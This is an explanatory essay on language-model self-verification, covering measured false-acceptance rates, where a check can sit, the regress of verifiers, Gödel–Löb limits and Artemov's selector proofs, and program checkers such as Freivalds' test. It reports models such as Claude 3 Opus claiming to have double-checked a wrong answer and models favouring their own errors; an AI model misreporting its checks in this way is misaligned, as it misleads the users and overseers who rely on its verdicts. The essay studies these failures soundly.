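# Can a language model check its own outputs, and where in the system should the check sit?

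## What self-checking is and where a check can sit

Self-checking means using a language model to test or improve its own answers. A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. These models produce wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so developers want some check before anyone relies on the output, and the easiest checker to use is the model itself. It can answer a question several times so that a program can compare the answers, it can grade an answer it has already given, or it can criticise that answer and rewrite it. Researchers disagree about how much this improves reliability and whether the check belongs inside the model or in a separate part of the system around it.

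### Generator, verifier and two kinds of error

*Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024) tested a range of models on a short puzzle: "Alice has 4 sisters and 1 brother. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is 5, because Alice is also his sister. The prompt also told the model to double-check its path to the solution. Claude 3 Opus, among the strongest models of its time, reasoned that the brother has the same number of sisters as Alice, wrote "I've double-checked the reasoning and can't find any mistakes in the logic", and answered 4.

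That model is several generations old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, give an example from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It answered 15 to a geometry problem about four lighthouses, but the correct answer is 96. When asked in a separate prompt to judge the solution, it returned "correct".

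In both cases one model fills two roles. The generator is the model, or the single call to a model, that produces the answer. The verifier is whatever judges that answer right or wrong, which may be the same model, another model, a program or a person. When a model judges its own answer, the usual term is self-verification. A plain prompt is enough to set it up: *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses one that shows the problem and the solution and asks for the word "Correct" or "Incorrect". *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) takes a graded score instead, from the probability that the model's next word is "True" rather than "False":

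$$c = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

Each $\ell$ combines the model's raw scores for different spellings of one word, and $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1.

A verifier can pass a wrong answer (false acceptance), as in the Alice and lighthouse cases, or fail a right one (false rejection). *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) measured both errors for Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. The model answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at the first attempt. When shown its own answers, it confirmed 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones.

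At those rates, about 755 of every 1,000 answers are right and 245 are wrong. The verifier accepts 740 of the right answers and 167 of the wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right about 82% of the time, not much better than the 75.5% before any check. It rejects only 93 answers, but 78 of those are wrong, so this verifier's rejections are much more informative than its acceptances.

A single accuracy figure can hide how poorly a verifier catches wrong answers. The verifier gives the right verdict on about 82% of the answers, but one that accepted every answer would still score 75.5%. *S²R* (2025) says of its own measurements that when most answers are right, approving all of them looks like good verification. *LUMOS* (2026) therefore counts all four combinations of the verifier's verdict and the answer's actual correctness before it computes any summary score.

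### Why the same model can answer differently

At each step a language model assigns a score $z_i$ to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A setting called temperature, $T$, governs how those scores become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and the same prompt gives, in principle, the same answer every time. When $T$ is above zero, the system draws each token at random according to $p_i$. One different token early in a solution can change everything after it, so repeated sampling produces a range of answers.

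A model can reject its own answer even at temperature zero, where that answer was already its top choice. Kumaran and colleagues compare generating an answer to recalling a fact, and judging an answer to recognising one. When judging, the model reads the question and the completed answer together, so it can assess how well they fit in a way that it did not when producing the answer. When Kumaran and colleagues ran Gemma at temperature zero and let it verify and answer again, its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. Random sampling can't explain that gain, so the model's judgement draws on at least some information that its first answer did not use.

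Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by trial and reward, to write out long working before their final answer. That working often includes checks, such as recomputing a sum or plugging a result back into an equation. So when an experiment compares a reasoning model with and without a separate check, the version without one has usually done some checking already.

### Three meanings of consistency

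Much of the case for self-checking rests on the word "consistency", which papers use for three different properties.

One way to check an answer is to see whether repeated samples agree. Self-consistency draws several answers to one question and returns the most common. It assumes, as *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) summarises it, that a hard problem has several routes to the one right answer, while mistakes lead to different answers. But samples sometimes repeat the same mistake. In *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2024) asked models how many full stops there are in the string ".!..!..!", which contains five. GPT-4o answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Llama 3 answered 5, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so a vote would have discarded its one correct answer. The share of questions with at least one correct sample is the oracle accuracy, which a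 perfect selector would reach. Headroom is the accuracy still to be gained, measured up to either that level or 100%. Across the twelve settings in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), agreement between samples always correlated with correctness, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6.

Another property is agreement between a model's answer and its later judgement of that answer. Claude 3 Opus was perfectly consistent in this sense about Alice's brother. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) studies how consistently models apply a concept across related prompts, which it also calls self-consistency. Across 440 pairings of a model with a medical concept, the more consistent models were *more* vulnerable to mistakes, once the analysis controlled for their scores on a medical benchmark. This counts against treating consistency as a mark of quality, but it doesn't show that making a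 given model more consistent would make it worse, because the association holds between models and not within any one of them.

Logicians use "consistent" in yet another sense, for a set of statements in which no two contradict each other. Models fail this test too, sometimes in the middle of a check. In one of Wu and Raghunathan's examples, Qwen3-8B marks a solution incorrect, explains that the count cannot be 54, then calculates that it is 54 and concludes that the solution was correct, although the true count is 48. But consistent statements can still be false. "The string has three full stops" and "the string has fewer than four full stops" don't contradict each other, even though both are false.

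All three properties compare a model's outputs with one another, but whether an output is correct depends on the facts. The comparison is most useful when outputs conflict. If two samples give different answers to a question that has only one, at least one sample is wrong, and a contradiction also proves that there is an error. Outputs can agree and still be wrong. Liang and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that consistency is "almost" correctness. How close it comes depends on why a model's errors agree when they do.

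### Six places for a check

A verifier can share the generator's weights and its context. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that store what the model has learned. The context is the text the model is given during a call. As the check moves further from the generator, the two stop sharing first one of these and then the other.

| Place of the check | What it shares with the generator | What it can add |
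|---|---|---|
| Within the same reasoning | Weights, prompt and all earlier steps | More computation, a second method |
| A later turn in the same conversation | Weights and the whole conversation | A rereading of the finished answer, plus whatever the new message contains |
| A fresh context with the same weights | Weights | A reading without the earlier working |
| A different model | The question, and probably much training data | Other knowledge, other habits of error |
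| A deterministic program | The specification, which the generator may have written | The exact result of running something |
| A person | Whatever they take on trust from the answer | Knowledge of what the user wanted, observation of the world |

A model can check its work within the same reasoning that produces the answer. These checks take little compute and happen often, but many change nothing. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) classifies the steps of written-out reasoning by what they achieve. A checking step counts as a repair only if it finds a real error and corrects it. A step that recomputes a number and gets the same result goes in the other class, whether the number was right or wrong. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tests the ability to repair errors directly, by giving a model the beginning of a solution with a planted error and seeing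 whether it recovers as it continues.

**A later turn.** Nezhurina and colleagues also asked models to reconsider their answers to the Alice puzzle. The models readily agreed but mostly gave the same number again. In rare cases, including one with Llama 3 70B, a model changed its wrong answer after the user insisted several times that there was a mistake. That insistence is a clue that the answer is wrong, so these few successes are weak evidence that a model could have found the mistake unaided.

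A check can run in a **fresh context**, where a new call to the model sees the answer but not the conversation or reasoning that produced it. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted five errors in each of 30 pieces of code and text and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them with different amounts of the history in view. Reviewing in a fresh session worked better than reviewing twice in the original session, but not significantly better than reviewing there once. The study is also small and its records are incomplete, so it only modestly supports the idea that seeing the old conversation is what makes a check worse.

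A model that checks its answer in a fresh context still uses the same weights, so it can repeat the same mistake. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh context. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to accept its own errors than those of the other five, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, although the prompt didn't reveal which model had written the answer. Hiding the answer and having the model solve the question again didn't help much either, since in 79.0% of cases the new attempt repeated the old error or made one compatible with it. Such errors are correlated, meaning that two answers or two checkers make them together more often than they would if their errors were independent. Medical images are probably a hard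 case, since Jin and colleagues found false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images.

Using a different model as the verifier removes a model's partiality to its own mistakes, but the verifier still has to be able to see the error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check solutions to difficult mathematics problems, both their own and each other's. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three, could not identify errors in the stronger models' work. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both did worst at catching errors in Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's poor result on its own work is better explained by errors that are hard to spot than by self-partiality. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* cites a similar result from business and finance, where model judges without a reference answer agreed with human experts mainly on questions that the judges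 could answer themselves.

The check can be **a deterministic program**, such as a compiler, a calculator or a database, which has no bias toward a particular answer. Nezhurina and colleagues asked Mixtral 8x22B to restate the Alice puzzle as a database query. The query was correct and returns 5 when run, but the model answered 4 in the same reply. Running the query would have caught the error. But the database can only evaluate the query it receives, and the model has to write that query. GPT-4o, which is far better at solving the puzzle, failed to translate it into a correct query. A sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer, is therefore sound only relative to a stated specification, and that specification may misstate the problem.

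**A person** checking the output can notice that the specification itself is wrong if they know what the question was for. But people are slow and expensive, and they are not wholly independent if they read the model's explanation before judging. Nezhurina and colleagues observed that wrong answers often came with persuasive justifications, which is especially dangerous for users with no simple way to check the result.

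A check is at a higher system level when a component outside the generating call receives the output and decides whether to accept it, reject it or try again. Such a check can sit in any of the last four places, including a new call to the same model.

How well a check works depends on the information it has, as well as its distance from the process that generated the output. Wu and Raghunathan found that a model that misses the flaw in its own solution can often locate it when shown a reference solution, even though the model's weights are the same.

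### Repeated rounds and stacked checkers

Two kinds of repetition get confused in discussions of self-checking. In a self-critique loop, a model criticises its answer, revises it and starts over. Wu and Raghunathan write out the general form, in which generator $G$ and verifier $V$ may be one model under different prompts. The generator produces a first solution $y_0$ to problem $x$. In round $r$ the verifier reads the latest solution and returns a verdict $v_r$ with written feedback $f_r$:

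$$(v_r, f_r) \sim V(\cdot \mid x, y_{r-1})$$

If the verdict is "reject", the generator writes a new solution $y_r$ using the problem, its previous attempt and the verifier's comments. The loop stops when the verifier accepts a solution or after a fixed number of rounds $R$. A false acceptance therefore ends the loop with a wrong answer, while a false rejection sends a correct answer back to be rewritten. Without the limit $R$, the loop would run forever if the verifier rejected every solution.

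Stacking, unlike looping, adds a further checker, called a meta-verifier, which checks whether the verifier's criticism was sound. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics system from 2025, trained its verifier with the help of a meta-verifier that had learned from human annotations. But the meta-verifier may need checking too, as may whatever checks it, and this problem, which has no natural end, is called the regress of verifiers. A loop needs a rule for when to stop, such as a cap on the number of rounds, but that rule doesn't make an unreliable verifier more reliable. A stack has to end with a checker that people have reason to trust without checking it in turn.

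For each kind of task, we need evidence on whether a model would have judged its own answer differently if that answer had been wrong. If it would, or if training can make it do so, the check can sit inside the model. If not, the check needs information from outside the model, and it matters a great deal which outside source can supply it.

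## How a chain of checkers can end, in logic and in program checking

Philosophers and mathematicians worried about the regress of verifiers, in which each checker needs another checker, long before anyone asked a language model to check its own work. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (Yampolskiy, 2016) collects several versions of this problem. Calude and colleagues apply it to any agent, human or computer, that checks a proof: eventually "one runs out of agents who could check the proof", and all of them could have been wrong. MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied computer proof, points out that anyone who accepts only formal, mechanical proofs should also demand one for the software that checks them. Fetzer, writing in 1988 about proofs that programs are correct, asks "How do we verify the verifiers?" He sees no special difficulty when the claim is about an abstract machine, but he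 thinks the regress starts when it is about a physical computer, because the reliability of the verifying program then matters too.

Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise the probability that a proof or program is correct, but never to 100%. He says the same limit applies to AI, since it can also serve as a verifier. This rules out certainty, but few users of a language model expect it. How much an extra verifier helps depends on whether the verifiers miss the same errors. Suppose each verifier misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, three verifiers in a row miss only 0.1%. But if 2% of errors are of a kind that every verifier misses, adding verifiers can't reduce the share missed below 2%.

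In practice every chain of checkers stops somewhere, and Yampolskiy says that it typically stops at a single human, whose inner workings nobody can verify. His classification of verifiers includes two other stopping points: a verifier that people accept without justification, as they accept an axiom, and a "self-verifier" that establishes its own accuracy. He warns that a self-verifier could contain an error that makes it wrongly certify itself. Gödel's work also limits self-verifiers, he says, and logicians have worked out exactly what that limit is.

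### What a formal theory can prove about itself

A formal theory is a set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. A theory "proves" a statement if the statement can be derived in this way. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, or PA, whose axioms describe the whole numbers and include the principle of induction. Gödel showed how to give every statement and derivation a code number, so that claims about proofs become claims about numbers, which can be written in PA.

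Write $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ for the code of the statement $\varphi$, and $\text{Proof}_T(p, x)$ for the claim that $p$ codes a derivation, in theory $T$, of the statement with code $x$. Then

$$\text{Prov}_T(x) \equiv \exists p\,\text{Proof}_T(p, x), \qquad \text{Con}(T) \equiv \forall p\,\neg\text{Proof}_T(p, \ulcorner 0=1\urcorner)$$

The first formula means that a statement has a proof. The second means that no number codes a proof of $0=1$, which is the usual way to express that $T$ is consistent. A program can easily check any one candidate proof by confirming that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. Consistency is harder to check because "no number" covers every candidate proof.

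**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem** says that if $T$ is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and has axioms that a program can recognise, then

$$T \nvdash \text{Con}(T)$$

where $\nvdash$ means "does not prove". A proof of $\text{Con}(T)$ inside $T$ would have been poor evidence in any case. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent. So among theories of this kind, the only ones that prove their own consistency formula are the inconsistent ones.

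The usual argument relies on three properties of provability, which Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, sets out. With $\Box\varphi$ as shorthand for $\text{Prov}_T(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)$, they are:

- (D1) if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $T$ proves $\Box\varphi$;
- (D2) $T$ proves $\Box(\varphi \to \psi) \to (\Box\varphi \to \Box\psi)$;
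- (D3) $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \Box\Box\varphi$.

Grobner also shows how to avoid the theorem by dropping these properties. If we redefine "provable" to mean "provable, and not the statement $0=1$", $T$ easily proves that $0=1$ is not "provable", because the definition excludes it. The theory may still contain a contradiction, which the new definition doesn't count as "provable".

**Löb's theorem** concerns a theory's trust in its own proofs. It would be useful if $T$ proved, for every $\varphi$, that if $\varphi$ has a proof then $\varphi$ holds. Löb showed that $T$ proves this only where it adds nothing:

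$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof is short. A standard construction yields a sentence $\psi$ for which $T$ proves $\psi \leftrightarrow (\Box\psi \to \varphi)$. From there:

1. By D1 and D2, $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to (\Box\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi)$.
2. D3 supplies $\Box\psi \to \Box\Box\psi$, so $T$ proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
3. By assumption $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \varphi$.
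4. That last formula is equivalent to $\psi$, so $T$ proves $\psi$ and, by D1, $\Box\psi$.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give $\varphi$.

Gödel's theorem follows if $\varphi$ is $0=1$. The formula $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$ is then another way to write $\text{Con}(T)$, so if $T$ proved it, $T$ would also prove $0=1$.

PA does not, in general, prove "if $\varphi$ has a proof, then $\varphi$", but it can prove this kind of statement about a specific proof that is written down. For each number $t$, PA proves "if $t$ codes a proof of $\varphi$, then $\varphi$", because a finite calculation settles whether $t$ codes such a proof. If it does, $\varphi$ is a theorem of PA, and the conditional follows. If it doesn't, PA proves that it doesn't, and the conditional follows because its "if" clause is false.

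**Tarski's undefinability theorem** is about truth. No formula $\text{True}(x)$ in the language of arithmetic satisfies

$$\text{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \leftrightarrow \varphi$$

for every sentence $\varphi$ of that language. If one did, the same construction would yield a sentence $\lambda$ equivalent to $\neg\text{True}(\ulcorner\lambda\urcorner)$, and therefore equivalent to its own negation. Partial versions do exist. For each $n$ there is a formula $\text{Tr}_n$ that defines truth for statements up to complexity $n$, but no single formula does it for all of them.

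### A ladder with no top

A theory that cannot prove its own consistency formula can be extended with that formula as a new axiom. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, writes out the ladder that results:

$$\mathsf{PA}_0 = \mathsf{PA}, \qquad \mathsf{PA}_{i+1} = \mathsf{PA}_i + \text{Con}(\mathsf{PA}_i), \qquad \mathsf{PA}^\omega = \bigcup_{i} \mathsf{PA}_i$$

Each theory trivially proves the consistency of the one below it, because that is one of its axioms. If the theories are consistent, none proves its own consistency formula. The same is true of the theory that combines them all, $\mathsf{PA}^\omega$, which proves $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA}_i)$ for every $i$ but not $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA}^\omega)$.

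Moving to stronger theories in this way shouldn't reassure anyone who doubts PA. The second theory has all of PA's axioms plus one more, so if PA is inconsistent, the second theory is too, and it would still prove PA consistent. A checker that relies on everything that what it checks relies on can't give an independent reason for trust.

Gödel's theorem also shows that a consistent theory can prove something false. Since PA does not prove $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA})$, adding the opposite axiom, $\neg\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA})$, creates no contradiction if PA has none. Yet the new theory proves the false statement that some number codes a PA-proof of $0=1$. Logicians interpret such theories using non-standard models, which satisfy all of PA's axioms but contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number $0, 1, 2, \ldots$ As Grobner notes, any element that counts as a "proof of $0=1$" in these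 models must be one of the extra ones. It doesn't correspond to any derivation that a person or a computer could write down.

### Artemov's challenge

Artemov argues that those extra elements have misled people about what Gödel showed. Hilbert, who in the 1920s hoped to prove mathematics free of contradiction, understood consistency as a claim about actual finite derivations. The formula $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA})$ quantifies over every element of every model, so it also rules out "proofs" that nobody could write. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, proposes that an infinite series of statements captures Hilbert's notion better: "0 does not code a derivation of $0=1$", "1 does not code a derivation of $0=1$" and so on. PA already proves each of these by calculation, so adding them all as axioms yields no new theorems, whereas adding $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA})$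 makes a stronger theory.

In *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2024) describes a method, which he traces back to Hilbert, for giving a finite proof of an infinite series of statements. A selector proof has two parts. The selector $s$ is a computable function that takes a number $n$ and returns a proof of the $n$th statement. What Artemov calls the verifier is an ordinary finite proof that the selector always succeeds. Mathematicians use such proofs without naming them. For example, to show that the product of two polynomials is always a polynomial, they give a recipe for computing the product's coefficients and show that it works for every pair.

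To prove PA consistent in this way, the selector takes a derivation $d$ and does the following:

1. It computes a number $n$ that bounds the complexity of every formula in $d$.
2. It builds the partial truth formula $\text{Tr}_n$.
3. It proves, line by line, that every axiom in $d$ satisfies $\text{Tr}_n$ and that the rules of inference preserve this property.
4. It proves that $0=1$ does not satisfy $\text{Tr}_n$, so $d$ cannot end in $0=1$.

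With $t : \varphi$ for "$t$ codes a proof of $\varphi$", PA then proves

$$\forall x\,\big[\,s(x) : \neg\,(x : (0=1))\,\big]$$

This doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem, since the formula means that each statement in the series has a proof, and Löb's theorem blocks the general step from "has a proof" to "is true". Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, calls a proof compact if the proofs of all its cases fit into one finite portion of PA. Gödel's theorem rules out compact proofs of consistency, but this one is not compact because it needs stronger induction axioms as $d$ gets more complex. Even the ladder has a selector proof of its own consistency. Any derivation in $\mathsf{PA}^\omega$ uses finitely many axioms, so it belongs to some $\mathsf{PA}_n$, and $\text{Con}(\mathsf{PA}_n)$ is an axiom one rung up.

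Logicians were sceptical when Artemov first circulated the idea in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). In *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, a message to the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, Chow (2019) said he had not worked through the details but saw no new philosophical insight. He noted that weaker, case-by-case versions of consistency were well known. For example, set theory proves that any finite set of its own axioms has a model. In *Provability of Consistency*, Heck (2019) objected that Artemov had given only a schema for proofs, since each derivation needs a different truth formula. Hilbert would then need a consistency proof for the schematic system, which would be stronger than PA.

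About a week later Heck granted that PA proves the general statement "for every $n$, PA proves that $n$ does not code a proof of $0=1$", but argued that this does very little to establish PA's consistency. Take any theory $T$ that contains basic arithmetic, and any number $n$. If $T$ is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that $n$ does not code a proof of $0=1$. If $T$ is consistent, then $n$ doesn't code such a proof, and $T$ can show this by calculation. So the general statement holds for $T$ either way, and a weak fragment of arithmetic proves it even for the inconsistent theory "PA plus the axiom $0=1$", which means it can't be a test of consistency.

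In *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Artemov (2019) replied that Heck had misunderstood him, because he had discussed that notion only to contrast it with his real proposal. Heck answered that the proof in the preprint was just an informal version of the notion Heck had criticised.

Artemov's 2026 paper describes a trick selector that first tests whether $x$ codes a proof of $0=1$. If it does, the selector uses the contradiction to derive whatever it needs. Otherwise, the selector writes out the calculation. PA proves that this selector always succeeds too. Artemov excludes it by requiring that a selector come from a "contentual" proof, one that gives a real reason why the derivation cannot end in a contradiction. Grobner turns this requirement into a procedure that extracts the finitely many axioms $d$ uses, takes the theory's own proof that those axioms are consistent, and concludes that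 $d$ doesn't prove $0=1$. His version covers PA, standard set theory and many of their extensions, and he says it doesn't challenge Gödel's theorem.

Someone outside the formal system still has to judge whether a selector gives a real reason or is only a trick. Artemov accepts this but replies that the standard view needs the same kind of judgement. Logicians reject contrived consistency formulas, such as one devised by Rosser that many theories can prove of themselves, because those formulas don't express what people mean by consistency. The reply is fair, but Artemov is still conceding that the formal certificate isn't enough on its own.

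Selector proofs also have a limit. Artemov reports that Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently found that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of $\mathsf{PA} + \text{Con}(\mathsf{PA})$, or of anything stronger. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, also finds a "firm upper limit on Artemov's program", though he considers selector proofs useful for showing that one theory is consistent if another is. The argument for PA also relies on induction for formulas of every complexity, which is exactly what someone who doubted PA would question. Artemov has a good case that "no theory can prove its own consistency" overstates Gödel's theorem, but he hasn't shown that a self-verifier gives a doubter an independent reason to trust it.

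### What carries over to a language model

Artemov says that his result removes a supposed logical barrier to self-verifying AI. Neither the barrier nor its removal matters much for language models as people use them today, because a language model has no fixed list of axioms and produces statements by sampling. It can contradict itself mid-check, as Qwen3-8B did over the count of 54, without going on to assert every statement. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits* (Majumdar, 2026) applies these theorems to generative systems, but only where a sufficiently expressive formal theory represents the system's reasoning.

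So Gödel's theorem doesn't predict how often a model will accept its own wrong answers, and PA's consistency has no bearing on the answer to the question about Alice's brother. Gemma's rate of 68% on trivia questions came from an experiment, and a better model could have a much lower rate without contradicting any theorem of logic.

The theorems apply more directly to formal proofs and programs that a model writes. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. So no verifier, including a language model, can correctly answer every such question about code. But a verifier can often check a single claim if it comes with the right evidence. Namjoshi and Zuck give the halting problem as an example in *Program Correctness through Self-Certification*. If someone claims that a program stops within 5,000 steps, a checker can test the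 claim by running the program for 5,000 steps, even though finding such a number is impossible in general.

### Checking each result with something simpler

We can verify a given proof within PA even though we can't verify all proofs at once, and software engineers use a similar distinction. *AλgoVista* (Collberg and Proebsting, 2000) describes three ways to gain confidence that a program $P$ computes a function $f$. A programmer can prove that $P$ is correct on every input, which takes great effort for all but simple programs. The programmer can test $P$ on sample inputs, but these may not resemble later inputs. Or the programmer can attach a checker that examines each result as $P$ produces it.

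How well the last method works depends on the problem. If a program claims that 83 is a factor of 8,051, one division confirms it, although finding factors of large numbers is hard. If a program claims to have found the cheapest route through a set of cities, checking that no cheaper route exists seems to be as hard as finding the route. One answer to a yes-or-no question may also have a shorter known proof than the other. A path that visits every point of a network once proves that such a path exists, but Namjoshi and Zuck know of no comparably short, elegant proof that no such path exists.

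A program can make its results easier to check by supplying a certificate, meaning extra output that shows why the answer is right. Suppose a sorting program receives the list (1, 5, 2) and returns (1, 2, 5). The checker has to confirm that the output is in order and that it contains exactly the original numbers. Checking the order takes one pass. To help the checker confirm that the numbers match, the program also returns (1, 3, 2), the input positions of the output's entries. The checker looks up each position and ticks it off, so that no position counts twice. The whole check takes time proportional to the length of the list.

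Namjoshi and Zuck describe this as a transfer of trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified one. In their notation, a checker is sound if

$$V(x, y, w) = \text{true} \;\Rightarrow\; (x, y) \in \psi$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $w$ the supporting evidence and $\psi$ the specification, the set of all acceptable input–output pairs. The program that produced $y$ doesn't appear in the condition, so one checker works for every sorting program. Even if the program is buggy, a wrong answer won't get through, because no evidence would make the checker accept it. A checker that rejects everything is also sound, so a useful one must accept as many correct answers as possible.

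Making a program produce a certificate for each run can take much less work than proving it correct on every input. Namjoshi and Zuck cite such a proof for a 1,000-line component of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The proof took about 10,000 lines and more than a year of expert work. Making a comparable component produce certificates took 200 extra lines and three weeks. The certificates guarantee only the runs that happen, which are the ones whose results people use.

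### Blum and Kannan's program checkers

Some checkers replace certainty with a very small probability of error. Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in *A (De)constructive Approach to Program Checking*, credit Blum and Kannan, along with Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, with founding the field in the 1980s. Under Blum and Kannan's definition, a checker for a function $f$ is a program that makes random choices. It receives an input $x$, a number $k$ that sets the required confidence, and a program $P$ that it may run on any inputs it chooses. It must satisfy two conditions:

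- if $P$ is correct on every input, the checker accepts with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$;
- if $P(x) \neq f(x)$, the checker rejects with probability at least $1 - 2^{-k}$.

With $k = 20$, the checker accepts a wrong answer less than once in a million times. This bound holds for every wrong answer and every faulty program, because the probability comes from the checker's own random choices. A false acceptance rate measured on test questions gives no such guarantee for the next question. The definition allows either verdict when $P$ is right on $x$ but wrong on other inputs, since a rejection would correctly report that $P$ has a bug.

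The definition so far would allow a checker to ignore $P$, compute $f(x)$ with a second program and compare the results, but then the second program would need checking too. Blum and Kannan therefore require the checker to be faster than $P$. If $P$ takes time $T(n)$ on inputs of size $n$, the checker's own work, not counting its calls to $P$, must take $o(T(n))$, so its running time as a fraction of $P$'s shrinks towards zero as inputs grow. A checker that fast can't simply repeat the computation. Collberg and Proebsting explain the rule as ensuring that the checker is efficient and uses a very different algorithm. Namjoshi and Zuck object to the rule because it ties the standard to whichever program is being checked. They would rather compare the cost of producing and checking a certificate with the cost of checking the answer directly against the specification.

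Speed is only a proxy for independence, since a fast checker can still contain the same misreading of the specification as the program. But requiring the checker to be faster makes the last link in the chain simpler than the one before it, which never happens in the ladder of theories. Gutfreund and colleagues showed that for a wide class of problems, the checker can be provably more efficient than the best possible program for the problem, by one measure of parallel computing time.

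Freivalds' test for matrix products is a good example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two tables with $n$ rows and $n$ columns by the school method takes about $n^3$ multiplications. Suppose a program claims that $AB = C$. The checker picks a column $r$ of $n$ random entries, each 0 or 1, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes about $n^2$ steps, and the checker does this three times. For $n = 1{,}000$, that is about 3 million steps, compared with a billion for multiplying two matrices by the standard method.

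If $C$ is correct, the two sides always match. If $C$ is wrong, the difference $D = AB - C$ has at least one entry that isn't zero, say in row $i$ and column $j$. The test misses the error only if $Dr$ is zero in every row, including row $i$:

$$D_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{m \neq j} D_{im}\,r_m = 0$$

Once the checker has chosen every entry of $r$ except $r_j$, the sum on the right is fixed. Changing $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the total by $D_{ij}$, which isn't zero, so at most one of the two choices makes the total zero. The test therefore misses the error at most half the time. Twenty independent rounds miss it with probability at most $2^{-20}$ and need only about 60 million steps.

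A small case shows the test at work:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. With $r = (1, 0)$, both sides equal (19, 43), so the check misses the error. With $r = (0, 1)$, the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so the check catches it. Two of the four possible choices of $r$ reveal the error.

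### Programs that correct themselves

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld went further and used a faulty program to correct its own errors. Suppose that a program $P$ computes $f(x) = ax \bmod p$, the remainder when $ax$ is divided by a prime $p$, correctly on 95% of inputs. A user who needs $f(x)$ for one particular $x$ doesn't know whether $P$ is wrong on that $x$, and running $P(x)$ again gives the same answer.

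The function has a useful property, $f(x + r) - f(r) = f(x)$, with all sums taken mod $p$. So the user picks $r$ at random from 0 to $p-1$ and computes

$$P(x + r) - P(r)$$

Since $r$ is random, it falls among the bad inputs with probability 5%. The number $x + r$ is just as random, because adding a fixed $x$ only shifts the whole range round, so it too has a 5% chance of being bad. The result is therefore wrong at most 10% of the time, whatever $x$ was. The user repeats this with five independent choices of $r$ and takes the majority answer. A majority can fail only if at least three of the five results are wrong, which happens with probability at most

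$$10(0.1)^3(0.9)^2 + 5(0.1)^4(0.9) + (0.1)^5 \approx 0.0086$$

or under 1%. Nine repetitions bring it under 0.1%.

For instance, let $p = 101$ and $a = 7$, and suppose that $P$ is wrong on the input 10, where the answer should be 70. With $r = 25$, the user asks for $P(35)$ and $P(25)$, and $P$ correctly returns 43 and 74. Their difference is $-31$, which is 70 mod 101, so the user gets the right answer without using $P(10)$.

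The method works because the chance of an error no longer depends on the original question. A hard input stays hard however often $P$ receives it, but the random inputs that replace it are no harder than average. Sampling a language model several times on the same question doesn't have this effect. Applying the method to a language model would require a way to turn a question into random other questions that the model usually answers correctly, and an exact rule for recovering the original answer from those answers. Arithmetic provides both for $f$, but there is no obvious equivalent for the puzzle about Alice's brother.

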